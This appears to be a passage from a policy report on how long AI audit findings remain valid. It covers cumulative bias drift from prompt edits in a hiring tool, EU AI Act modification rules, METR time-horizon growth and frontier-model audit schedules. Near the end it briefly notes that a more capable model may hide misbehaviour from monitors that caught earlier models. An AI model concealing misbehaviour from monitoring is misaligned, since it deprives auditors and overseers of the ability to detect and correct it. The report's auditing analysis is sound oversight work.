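A partial retest saves less here than elsewhere, because running 299 pairs costs only about $6 at the price assumed earlier. The firm could run them after every change that might affect the scores. Writing suitable CVs for a new group of jobs and having an auditor judge them takes much longer. The firm can therefore use automated tests for most prompt edits, while the auditor concentrates on the four model swaps and the schools. If the firm spaces the swaps evenly, each of the auditor's findings holds for about three months, regardless of the expiry date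 on the certificate.

The legal answers could be different. If the firm planned for model swaps in its EU assessment, a swap may not be a substantial modification, even though the old measurement no longer applies. The legal answer for the sale to schools depends on how the firm described the tool's purpose. If it wrote "ranking applicants for any job", teachers are already included, but then the firm should have tested a much wider range of CVs at the start.

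The effects of the 48 prompt edits could also add up. Suppose the firm compared each version only with the one before it, and passed it if the gap between men's and women's average scores had changed by no more than 0.1 points. If every edit widened the gap by 0.1 points, it would grow by 4.8 points in a year, and every version would still pass. If the direction of each change were random, the total change would typically be about 0.7 points. But edits often have a common purpose, such as rewarding long experience, so the firm should not assume that their effects will cancel out.

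The firm's actual rule avoids this problem, because it holds back any release with an average gap of more than one point, however small the latest change was. But the rule checks only the overall average, in which opposite gaps for different kinds of job can cancel out. The firm should therefore compare each new version with version 240 as well as with the previous one, separately for each kind of job. The AI Act offers little help with gradual change, because its definition, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, refers to "a change" and does not explain how to add up small ones.

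The auditor can write these limits into the report: "This result applies to version 240 and to later versions that use the same language model and pass the tests listed below. It lapses if the firm changes the model, if the average score in the nightly check moves by more than half a point without explanation, or on 31 December 2027, whichever comes first. It covers only jobs in office work, nursing and driving." A customer could check most of these conditions without calling the auditor if the firm publishes its change log.

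### Yearly audits of frontier models

Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing different parts of a frontier developer on different schedules. An auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, look at training runs, releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings and behaviour that can change daily. A yearly audit, such as the one Illinois will require, is frequent enough only for governance and safety culture.

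METR's estimates show how much can change in between. In November 2026, it reported that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the trend continues, the horizon will grow roughly tenfold in a year. At the same rate, it would have grown by about 60% during the eleven weeks that METR spent at Anthropic.

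This tenfold growth comes mainly from new models replacing old ones. A model the auditor has already tested keeps the same weights unless the developer changes them, though better tools can help it do more. The growth does not mean that risk also rises tenfold, because a model that can work for longer may behave better or worse than its predecessor. METR also measures mostly software tasks, so its figure does not show whether a hiring tool favours men.

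An auditor should be careful with any conclusion that depends on what models cannot do. Suppose an auditor decides that a developer's models are safe because a certain kind of attack would require a time horizon four times as long as the models have now. At METR's doubling rate, that margin would last two doublings, or about seven months, which is less than the time between yearly audits. A tenfold margin would last about a year. METR reached a conclusion of this kind when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

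Findings about controls may last longer. A finding that a developer requires two people to approve every release would remain true if the developer built a more capable model. But a monitoring system that caught last year's models misbehaving may miss the same behaviour in a model that is better at hiding it, so the auditor would have to test the system against each new generation. For conclusions that depend on a model's limited capabilities, the auditor could state the longest time horizon a model can have while the conclusions still hold. The developer would then need a new review as soon as any of its models, including those it uses only internally, passed that limit.
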